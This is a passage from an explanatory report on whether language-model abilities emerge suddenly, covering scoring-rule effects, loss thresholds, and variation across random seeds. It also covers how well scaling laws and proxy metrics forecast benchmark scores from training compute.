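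In this task, a model that uses only two of the three correct bits still guesses the output correctly only half the time, because the third bit can reverse the answer. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16. During training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps, one for each output whose correct bits the model had found. Models trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

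The task became harder when each output depended on about half of the input. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, and a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a constant to the attention scores to favour the correct positions, training finished in under 1,000 steps, so the obstacle had been finding the relevant bits rather than doing the calculation. With 32 input bits, models failed on almost every version except those in which each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

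Adding attention heads made learning faster, probably because each head is another chance to find the pattern. MLP-Mixer, a design that replaces attention with a learned but fixed mixture of positions, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse on a second artificial task, in which the same local pattern recurs at every position. When a learned ability appears therefore depends partly on how engineers design the network, and a new design could bring an ability forward without more training compute.

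These experiments cover only elementary skills in models of up to 410 million parameters. The artificial tasks also use fixed positions, whereas much of language depends on content. It is unknown whether the same bottleneck delays abilities such as planning a long piece of software.

### Jumps between model sizes

The dispute over sudden abilities began with comparisons between finished models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper listed dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance across several model sizes and then rose far above it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored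 80%.

Another of the 2022 examples shows how failure at one size can mislead. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later passed the test without the architectural change they had suggested.

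Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these thresholds. They also warned that a test which accepts only a perfect answer can hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they considered this at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right.

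### What the scoring rule contributes

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the warning about scoring into a general objection. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and that the test counts an answer of *L* tokens only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chances multiply, as they did for the ten steps of an exploit:

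score ≈ *p*ᴸ

For an answer of ten tokens, steady progress per token produces this:

| Accuracy per token | Share of ten-token answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, while the score rises more than eightfold. At an accuracy of 0.50, the score would be about one in a thousand, so a model would usually get zero on a 100-question test. On a graph of these scores, small models seem to lack the ability altogether. The researchers acknowledge that errors are not independent, but they found that assuming independence reproduced the published curves fairly well.

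"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The researchers kept the models' answers but replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. The jumps became smooth curves. A test with many more questions showed that even the smallest models scored above chance under the original rule. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose, using networks that compress and reconstruct small pictures. As the networks grew, their average error fell smoothly, but the number of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly.

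They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the claimed examples came. Over 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules, exact match or the choice of the single most probable option. This does not mean that 92% of the jumps disappeared under another rule. The researchers could check for that only in models whose outputs were available, such as Google's LaMDA, whose jumps did disappear.

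In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." Schaeffer and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they write that language models may well have emergent abilities and that their criticism applies to some of the earlier claims.

Even where the objection holds, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits in the account number correct goes to the wrong account. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about practical and policy decisions in general. The 2023 paper is useful to forecasters because it suggests what to measure in small models. If accuracy per token follows a smooth trend, a forecaster can extend the trend and convert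 it into the score that users will see.

### A threshold in the loss

Some jumps in test scores remain when researchers change the scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and were trained on different amounts of text. When the researchers plotted test scores against pre-training loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained on a lot of text did as well as a larger one that reached the same loss with less text.

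On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed. Those four were two collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and a set of school mathematics problems in both languages. At a loss of 2.2, a model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%. None of 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, rose clearly above chance on these four tests, so their scores gave no sign of the later improvement.

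Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability of the correct option, and it showed the same threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that a lower score is better. It improved before the threshold as well, but this can be deceptive. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

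(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

without knowing anything about the question. A model that is confidently wrong scores worse than that, and it can improve to 0.75 simply by becoming less sure of itself. The models only got below 0.75 after they had passed the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score for LaMDA, so part of the smooth progress that they saw there may have been of this kind. Snell and colleagues also found that jumps on MMLU and on a test of common sense survived a change to probabilities.

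Du and colleagues proposed to define an ability as emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This connects the threshold to model size. With the amount of training text fixed, the loss falls with the number of parameters *N* along a smooth curve, *L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where *L*∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. A loss threshold η then implies a critical size:

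*N* = *N*₀ (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α)

An ability can therefore appear suddenly even when the loss follows a smooth law. But the law can't be used to predict η, which the researchers found only by training models past it. The value 2.2 also isn't universal, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens.

### The same training, hundreds of times

Studies of scaling usually train one model of each size, but in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models from 200 random seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, written backwards and with position markers, and then had to add 40-digit numbers, with credit only for completely correct answers.

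At the smallest sizes, every run failed. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a low-scoring cluster and a high-scoring one. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from low to high at a certain size, but the average over all runs rose more gradually, as did the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score within that group. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, when highly successful runs suddenly appeared.

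Zhao and colleagues interpret that step as the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting experiments, too, one-layer models handled sequences of the training length almost perfectly but never longer ones, however wide the models were. Above the minimum, some models succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did, so anyone who had trained only one model of each size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

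The same experiment could also produce curves of quite different shapes depending on the random seeds. In counting, one series of models improved nearly linearly with size and another jumped, although both used the same data and settings. Average performance even fell for a while as the models became wider, then rose again. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

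The researchers checked whether their all-or-nothing scoring had created the clusters. The clusters remained when they instead measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over the test. They used the worst token because an average over all tokens would hide the rare errors that make a long sum wrong.

To try the same thing on a real language model, they took Qwen2.5, an open model family, and gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 reinitialisations for each mixture (an appendix gives 20 for the larger model's mixtures). This is much cheaper than 80 complete training runs, though it is only a substitute for them. In the version with 500 million parameters, the outcome depended on the share of MMLU questions:

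| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Results across seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | most runs near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| more than 20% | all runs around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means that the model did not produce a valid answer. At the 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25% or above in every run. The clusters also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that there was only one cluster (*p* < 0.001). At the 5% mixture, the loss also showed separate groups among the failing runs that could not be distinguished by accuracy. In contrast, the loss on the training text had a smooth distribution with a single peak across the 80 seeds, so two runs can look equally good to their developers on this measure and still differ in what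 they can do.

The experiment mostly measured whether a model had relearned the format of a multiple-choice test, which is a modest ability. The knowledge behind the better scores came largely from Qwen's original training. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a large model's ability to do mathematics depends on chance.

In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" distinguishes the rules, because the correct question begins with "Does" and the simpler rule produces "Doesn't". On sentences like this, most runs with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Models with six layers were more consistent, but the random seed still influenced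 which rule they followed, and most runs scored 100% while some scored 0%.

### How a smooth trend produces a jump

Gradual change across many training runs can look sudden in a single run. If each run has a probability *P* of acquiring an ability, and scores 0.9 with the ability and 0 without it, the mean score is 0.9 × *P*, so it changes gradually if *P* does.

| Chance of success | Mean score | Commonest score |
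|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.9 |

As the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the mean score climbs steadily from 0.18 to 0.72, while the most common score jumps from 0 to 0.9. Suppose a laboratory trains a smaller model, at a size where the chance of success is 0.4, and a larger one, at a size where it is 0.6. With probability 0.36, the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like emergence. With probability 0.16, the smaller model succeeds and the larger one fails, so the ability seems to disappear as models get larger. Otherwise, both succeed or both fail, and the laboratory sees no change.

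This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. Those who believe in emergence are right that an individual model may either have an ability or lack it, and that some abilities need a minimum size, but they would be wrong to assume that a jump first appears at that minimum. Those who call emergence a mirage are right that a smooth change can underlie a jump. In these experiments, however, the smooth quantity is a probability across training runs, and no change of scoring rule will reveal it in a single model. The exact-match effect is also real, and both effects can shape the same curve, so which one matters more has to be determined for each task.

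### Complaints about the word

Part of the disagreement is verbal, because researchers use "emergence" to mean different things. CSET applies the word to everything a neural network can do. Wei and colleagues require a difference between small and large models, while Du and colleagues require one between models with high and low loss. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the narrower claim that abilities change sharply and unpredictably with size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this literature, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail measure but improves steadily under a finer one. It should under Wei and colleagues' 2022 definition, which requires only that the ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. But applying that definition requires choosing what score counts as present, which reintroduces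 a cutoff.

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, object to most of these uses. They argue that in physics and biology, a property is emergent if it allows a new and much shorter description of a system that still predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can use pressure and density to calculate the flow of water without tracking individual molecules. Such a property may appear suddenly, but "there is no requirement for discontinuity". A sudden improvement alone does not prove that a property is emergent, since even an ordinary computer program may start to work only when its author adds the last line.

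Krakauer and colleagues distinguish between systems whose order comes from many simple parts following simple rules, as in a crystal, and systems that take their order from a complex environment. Language models belong to the second group, because training adjusts every weight to fit an enormous body of human text. A test score can't show whether such a model has formed a compact internal scheme or a vast collection of special cases, so Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network. A calculator, in their example, has many engineered functions and great capability, but it can't adapt those functions to new problems.

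The patching experiments supply some of the evidence they ask for, since "look up what followed last time and copy it" is a short description that predicts what a group of attention heads will do. That evidence covers only one simple skill, though. Their stricter definition is more useful for explaining how a model works than for predicting when an ability will arrive, because a capability that rests on a million special cases can have the same consequences as one that rests on a simple rule.

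### Forecasting an ability that no model has yet shown

If chance partly determines what a model learns, a forecast needs both the probability that a training run of a given size acquires the ability and the expected performance of a run that does. A single predicted score of 0.45 could mean that every run will score 0.45, or that half will score 0.9 and the rest zero. The difference matters a great deal for a dangerous ability, because a test that finds nothing in one model does not show that the next model of the same size will lack the ability.

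Estimating such probabilities precisely takes many training runs. When all ten Pythia runs of one size succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). With 80 successes out of 80, the limit falls to about 4%. Nobody can afford 80 full training runs of a leading model, and the largest model in the repeated-seed experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. Very large models plausibly acquire most common skills with near certainty, as the larger Pythia models did with repetition, and chance may matter mainly for skills near the limit of what a given size can learn. No experiment has tested this at the scale of commercial models. Their developers can also train specifically for an ability that pre-training failed to produce, for example with reinforcement learning.

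There is a cheaper way to get an early warning. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weaker models on a task at which they still performed no better than chance, and found that fine-tuning moved the start of the ability to models with a higher loss. More fine-tuning data moved it further. They described the score of a model with pre-training loss *L* by

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

where *B* is the score before the ability appears, *A* is the rate of improvement afterwards and *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. They then fitted a curve for how *E* depends on the number *D* of fine-tuning examples:

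*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

To predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning, they extended this curve down to the few solved examples a user might put in a prompt.

Snell and colleagues tried the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and school mathematics, using checkpoints of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve only to models too weak to do the task from a prompt. It predicted to within 0.1 the loss at which the ability would appear, and in some cases the prediction held for models with up to four times as much training compute. That is a short lead compared with the gap of about 13 times in compute between the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, over which addition improved from 8% to 80%.

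The tests were also retrospective, on tasks that larger models were already known to solve. The method gives a range of uncertainty, but the checkpoints at each size came from a single training run, so the range may leave out the variation between seeds that Zhao and colleagues observed. A more basic limit is that somebody has to think of the ability beforehand and collect examples of it, often several hundred, so the method gives no warning of abilities that arise as unexpected by-products of training.

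## Predicting test scores from training compute

Once small models score above chance on a test, forecasters can fit a curve to their scores and extend it to larger models before anyone trains them. This is useful to developers because a single large training run can cost millions of dollars. Similar forecasts of a model's loss work well. Forecasts of test scores, which are closer to what users care about, have a mixed record, and researchers disagree about how reliable they are.

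### The scaling law for loss

The most widely used scaling law gives the pre-training loss *L* as

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*∞ + *a*/*N*^μ + *b*/*D*^ν

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because even a perfect predictor can't always know which word comes next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers train many small models, measure their losses, and choose the five constants (*L*∞, *a*, *b*, μ and ν) that fit best. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues with popularizing this form.

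Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the training compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*. A developer can waste compute by training a huge model on very little text, or the reverse. The best split is the one at which shifting a little compute from parameters to data no longer lowers the loss. Both extra terms then shrink together as compute grows, and the law simplifies to

*L* − *L*∞ ∝ *C*^(−μν/(μ+ν))

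As an example with invented numbers, suppose μ and ν are both 0.3, so the exponent is −0.15, and a model has a loss of 2.5, of which 1.7 is irreducible. Ten times the compute cuts the remaining 0.8 to about 0.57, for a total loss of 2.27. A hundred times the compute cuts it to 0.40, for a total of 2.10.

Even this law took researchers years to work out. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data as compute increases. Developers who followed this advice trained several large models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues then concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. A later study traced the disagreement to details such as which weights the researchers counted and how they set the step size early in training.

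### Why scores are harder to predict

The loss is an average over a very large number of predictions, each graded on a continuous scale. A test score usually counts passes and failures on a few hundred or a few thousand questions. If a model would get half of all such questions right, its score on a 200-question test has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Models also improve at different rates on different questions, so the shape of the curve of test score against compute depends on the mix of questions in the test.

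Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong ones 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. It picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right option 0.40 but one of the wrong options 0.45, so it picks the wrong answer. The loss on the right answer fell from 1.20 to 0.92, yet the score on this question dropped from one to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had traced some sudden gains to the choice of scoring rule in an earlier paper, published a 2025 paper on why predicting the abilities of leading models has "remained elusive". Lourie and colleagues cite both papers for the view that well-chosen measures remove some of the irregularity, and add that some remains.

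The loss can also fall a long way without affecting a score. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two older model families with up to 30 billion parameters on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. The loss fell by 31% between the smallest and the largest model, while accuracy stayed at 19–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence for a permanent ceiling, because the experiments date from January 2024 and unmodified versions of two of these models scored 44% and 50% on MMLU questions in another experiment in the same paper. The flat accuracy does fit Du and colleagues' finding that MMLU scores stay at chance until the loss passes a threshold.

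### Through the loss or straight to the score

Many forecasters predict a score from compute in two steps. They first fit a law that predicts the loss from compute, then a curve that converts the loss into a score. For its Llama 3 models, Meta related training compute to the loss on the correct answers of a test, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

The method carries two sources of error. If *s* is the slope of the second curve at the predicted loss, then roughly

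error in the score ≈ *s* × (error in the loss) + (error of the second curve)

In an invented example, accuracy rises by two percentage points for every 0.01 that the loss falls. If the loss forecast is wrong by 0.02, the predicted score is off by four points. If the curve that predicts accuracy from loss is also wrong by three points in the same direction, the forecast misses by seven. The two errors can also cancel, and where that curve is flat, an error in the loss has little effect on the predicted score. But a larger model usually has a lower loss than any model in the fit, so the forecaster has to extend both this curve and the one that predicts loss from compute beyond the data.

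The alternative is to predict the score directly from compute. The best-known early example is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models trained with about a thousandth of the compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems checked by running the code. It predicted the average of the logarithms of the pass rates, and noted that results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

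### Apple's direct law

The most thorough test of the direct approach comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 training experiments for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, using models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% general web pages, 15% program code and 10% mathematics. They tested the models on twelve well-known benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. For the main results, they trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, close to the best ratio in Hoffmann and colleagues' study.

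They proposed that a score *Q* between 0 and 1 follows

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

where *C* is the training compute, and *A* and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The logarithm is the natural one. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and *Q* rises towards 1.

Suppose a model scores 0.40 on a benchmark and the fitted α is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in compute then divides −log *Q* by 10^0.2, or about 1.58.

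| Training compute | −log *Q* | Score *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| a hundredth | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| a tenth | 1.45 | 0.23 |
| the model's own | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 10 times | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 100 times | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 times | 0.23 | 0.79 |

The score rises 13 points over the first tenfold increase in compute in the table, 17 over the second and only 10 over the last. The curve is therefore S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic scale, which is why Krajewski and colleagues applied the power law to the logarithm of the score. A power law in the score itself would bend downwards throughout, but some of their benchmarks first curved upwards.

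Multiple-choice tests need a correction, because a model that knows nothing still gets some questions right. The researchers rescaled those scores with

*Q*′ = (*Q* − *Q*ᵣ)/(1 − *Q*ᵣ)

where *Q*ᵣ is the score from guessing. With four options and a raw score of 0.55, the corrected score is 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. If the law then predicts 0.56 at ten times the compute, the raw score should be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.67. For most of these tests, the researchers estimated *Q*ᵣ from ten tiny models instead of assuming pure chance. On PIQA, a test of practical physical reasoning with two options per question, the estimate was 0.53.

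To test the law, they fitted it to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean absolute error across the twelve benchmarks was 0.020, or two percentage points. It varied considerably between them:

| Benchmark | Task | Mean absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | science questions | 0.005 | 0.6% |
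| ARC-Challenge | harder school science questions | 0.007 | 1.3% |
| HumanEval | short programs | 0.017 | 5.1% |
| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 0.030 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics problems | 0.056 | 9.7% |
| LBPP | harder programming problems | 0.015 | 13.4% |

GSM8K had the largest absolute prediction error. LBPP had the largest relative error, because the models solved so few of its problems that even a small error was large relative to the score. Unlike the multiple-choice tests, GSM8K and LBPP require a model to produce its own answer.

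The researchers compared their law with a more flexible formula that has six constants and allows one bend in the trend. The flexible formula had a mean error of 0.025, and each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. The main reasons to prefer the simple law are therefore that it has fewer constants and that its results varied less when the researchers changed which models they used for the fit.

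The two-stage method did worse, with mean errors of 0.044 and 0.047 for two versions of the second curve, against 0.015 for the direct law. On ARC-Challenge, the S-shaped version fitted the smaller models more closely than the six-constant formula did but predicted the larger ones less accurately, so a close fit to past results does not guarantee a good forecast. The paper describes the mean errors as averages over all benchmarks, but the direct law's figures match its averages over only five multiple-choice tests. The comparison therefore probably leaves out mathematics and programming, where forecasting was hardest.

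Krajewski and colleagues also extended the law to models with different amounts of text per parameter. They replaced the right-hand side with *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, which has the form of the loss law without the irreducible part. The mean error was 0.018 on runs left out of the fit. They extended the law to programming tests by modelling pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute. The mean error on the runs left out was 0.028.

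The basic law assumes that a model with enough compute would answer every question correctly, but real tests contain mislabelled and ambiguous questions. When the researchers estimated a maximum score from the data, they got a plausible 0.91 for HellaSwag, and the error there fell from 0.030 to 0.008. The same method gave a maximum of 0.51 for WebQS, a test of factual questions, which they thought was probably wrong. Scores from models still far below the maximum provide little information about where it is.

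A factor of 6.7 is a short extrapolation, and the models were small by commercial standards. The largest run used about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/66 of the compute Google had used to train PaLM by 2022. The fit also excluded any model that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores are noisy. The law therefore applies only after an ability has begun to show, and can't be used to predict when that will happen.

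### The case against a general law

Earlier the same year, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, had reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had predicted scores from the loss with a formula of this kind:

score = *a* × exp(*c* × loss) + *b*

If the scaling law holds, a graph of the score against exp(*c* × loss) is a straight line. The 46 tasks came from established tests, including HellaSwag and BIG-Bench, and only 18 of them (39%) produced a nearly straight line. On the other 28, depending on the task, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

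The text used to measure loss also mattered. Comparing models trained on different collections requires a common validation text, since their training losses are measured on different material. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at the same loss. This is probably because C4 prepares models poorly for code, so their high loss on code is a poor measure of their common sense. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the validation text reversed which collection looked better.

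Small differences in procedure could also change the trends. Ten tasks appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' study and a second large study, and three of them showed noticeably different trends in the two. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

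### How far the two studies conflict

The 39% is the share of tasks in one set of experiments whose scores followed a particular formula. It is not the share of forecasts that succeed, because Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves by shape and did not use them to predict the scores of larger models. Krajewski and colleagues did predict larger models' scores, but from compute instead of loss, and with a formula that allows an S-shape. That formula might fit some of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues classed as sudden jumps.

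Apple's law cannot reproduce a score that falls as compute grows, because with positive *A* and α it always predicts that more compute raises the score. Krajewski and colleagues accept that collections like BIG-Bench, which mix very different questions, may show sudden jumps or reversals. They did not apply their law to the 46 tasks, though that would have been the most informative comparison.

The Apple researchers also worked under more favourable conditions. They kept the data and the training method fixed, included code and mathematics in the training text, and chose twelve popular benchmarks. When they trained a second set of models on C4 alone, the law still fitted eight of the tests, but the models scored at chance on mathematics and programming.

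The two studies are therefore largely compatible. A developer with a clean curve from its own models, all trained in the same way, can reasonably extend it to several times as much compute. But a new test, or another developer's models, may not produce such a curve. Krajewski and colleagues say their claims depend on the data and are reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which differs between tasks.

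### Better small experiments

Part of the irregularity may come from poorly trained small models. Before training, developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size and the number of examples in each batch. Lourie and colleagues showed in 2026 that these choices can completely hide a scaling law for loss. They estimated the law from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 16, they could not estimate it reliably. With 64, the law was clear but the estimate was imprecise, and with 256 the estimate was accurate.

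Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including a good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. A forecaster who tries four combinations at every size will often make the smallest models look worse than they could be, which distorts the slope of the fitted curve.

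Such a search is feasible because compute grows with the square of model size when parameters and data grow together. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. The law predicted losses accurately across about a tenfold increase in model size, but forecasts beyond that range were unreliable even with good tuning. Estimates from separate samples of 128 runs diverged, mainly because small models provide little information about the irreducible loss *L*∞.

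The researchers ran into this problem when they compared two transformer designs, which rescale the numbers inside the network either before or after each component. Rescaling before was better at every size they tested. The fitted curves predicted that rescaling after would eventually do better if each design could have its own value of *L*∞, but not if both shared a single value. The prediction for very large models therefore depended on an assumption about *L*∞ that the experiments could not settle.

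Lourie and colleagues conclude that developers who keep the training data fixed can choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute, even without knowing what a model with that loss will be able to do. This conclusion relies on earlier research, which found that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size, settings or architecture. The 2026 study checks this finding on a few tasks, where both transformer designs followed a common curve. The rule is probably only approximate, since the repeated-seed experiments described earlier found runs with similar losses and different abilities. It also stops working when the data change, and a change in the data is often what a developer most wants to evaluate.

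### Measuring models against expert solutions

Another way to improve forecasts is to replace the general loss with a measure tied to the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still assign a high probability to the next step of a good solution, so this measure can show progress while the test score is still at chance.

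For each token *t* of the solution, they calculate a quantity *m*ₜ, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely ones. They then take an average with weights *w*ₜ, which can emphasise rare words or points where the model is unsure:

proxy = Σ *w*ₜ*m*ₜ / Σ *w*ₜ

Suppose a model ranks three of four tokens among its top five predictions but misses the fourth, which is rare. The unweighted average is 0.75. If the rare token counts three times as much as each of the others, the proxy is 3/6 = 0.50. Combining ten such quantities with eight weighting systems gives 80 possible proxies.

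Patel and colleagues first used the proxies to rank 18 models from six families on difficult mathematics, science and programming tests. A combination of proxies, chosen with the help of other tests, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement. Loss on general web text had a correlation of only 0.36. The models had different training data, so the low correlation for loss does not conflict with Lourie and colleagues' rule for models that share their data.

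They then tried to forecast the progress of one model, OLMo-3-7B, on ten multiple-choice tests. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the scores at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. The average error was 0.024 with the proxies, 0.059 with the loss and 0.055 with compute alone.

Accuracy varied considerably between tests. The proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten, and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they missed by 0.069 while the forecast from compute was almost exact. This comparison covered only the step from proxy to score. Patel and colleagues checked separately whether the proxies themselves can be extrapolated, over a roughly fourfold increase in compute, and found errors of around 3% of each proxy's range. A real forecast would have to combine both steps, so errors could again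 compound. All of this evidence comes from later stages of a single training run, so it does not show that the method works for a larger model.

### What the formulas leave out

A scaling law describes what happens when a developer scales up the same training method, so it may no longer hold if the training data changes. Apple's models trained only on C4 used as much compute as many of those that learned some mathematics, and a law based on total compute cannot account for the difference.

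Scores also depend on test conditions. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 511 solved examples before each question. Scores rose quickly with the first few examples and then levelled off, so a single amount of training compute corresponds to a range of scores. The paper's formula multiplies a term for compute by a term for prompt length, and was fitted to versions of two Llama 2 models. It predicted the scores of the larger Llama-2-70B to within about 0.03 on all three kinds of task, but was off by 0.26 for Google's Gemma-2-2B on common-sense questions. The fit used essentially two values of compute, just enough to set the two free constants in the compute term, so it could not test whether that term had the right shape.

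Fitting a law also requires scores. If every existing model fails at a task, forecasters need another signal, such as expert solutions or the fine-tuned small models that Snell and colleagues used. A skill that nobody has thought to test has no score to predict, so developers can forecast results on a dozen benchmarks to within a few points and still be surprised by the finished model's other abilities.

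Finally, the constants are specific to one way of training. Krajewski and colleagues used one transformer design and did not test networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, or models that look up documents. They warn that the exponents may differ for other methods. They also fitted their laws to models straight after pre-training, and note that later training can change the scores. Commercial developers now do a lot of this later training, much of it with reinforcement learning.

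## Reinforcement learning after pre-training: new abilities or more reliable old ones

Commercial developers have rapidly increased the computation they use for reinforcement learning after pre-training. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for this stage of its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the computation it used for pre-training. OpenAI increased the computation for this stage more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures.

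Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a pre-trained model new methods or makes it more likely to use methods it already has. If the second view is right, a forecaster could predict much of what the model will be able to do after this training by letting the pre-trained model try each problem hundreds of times.

### From a checked answer to a changed model

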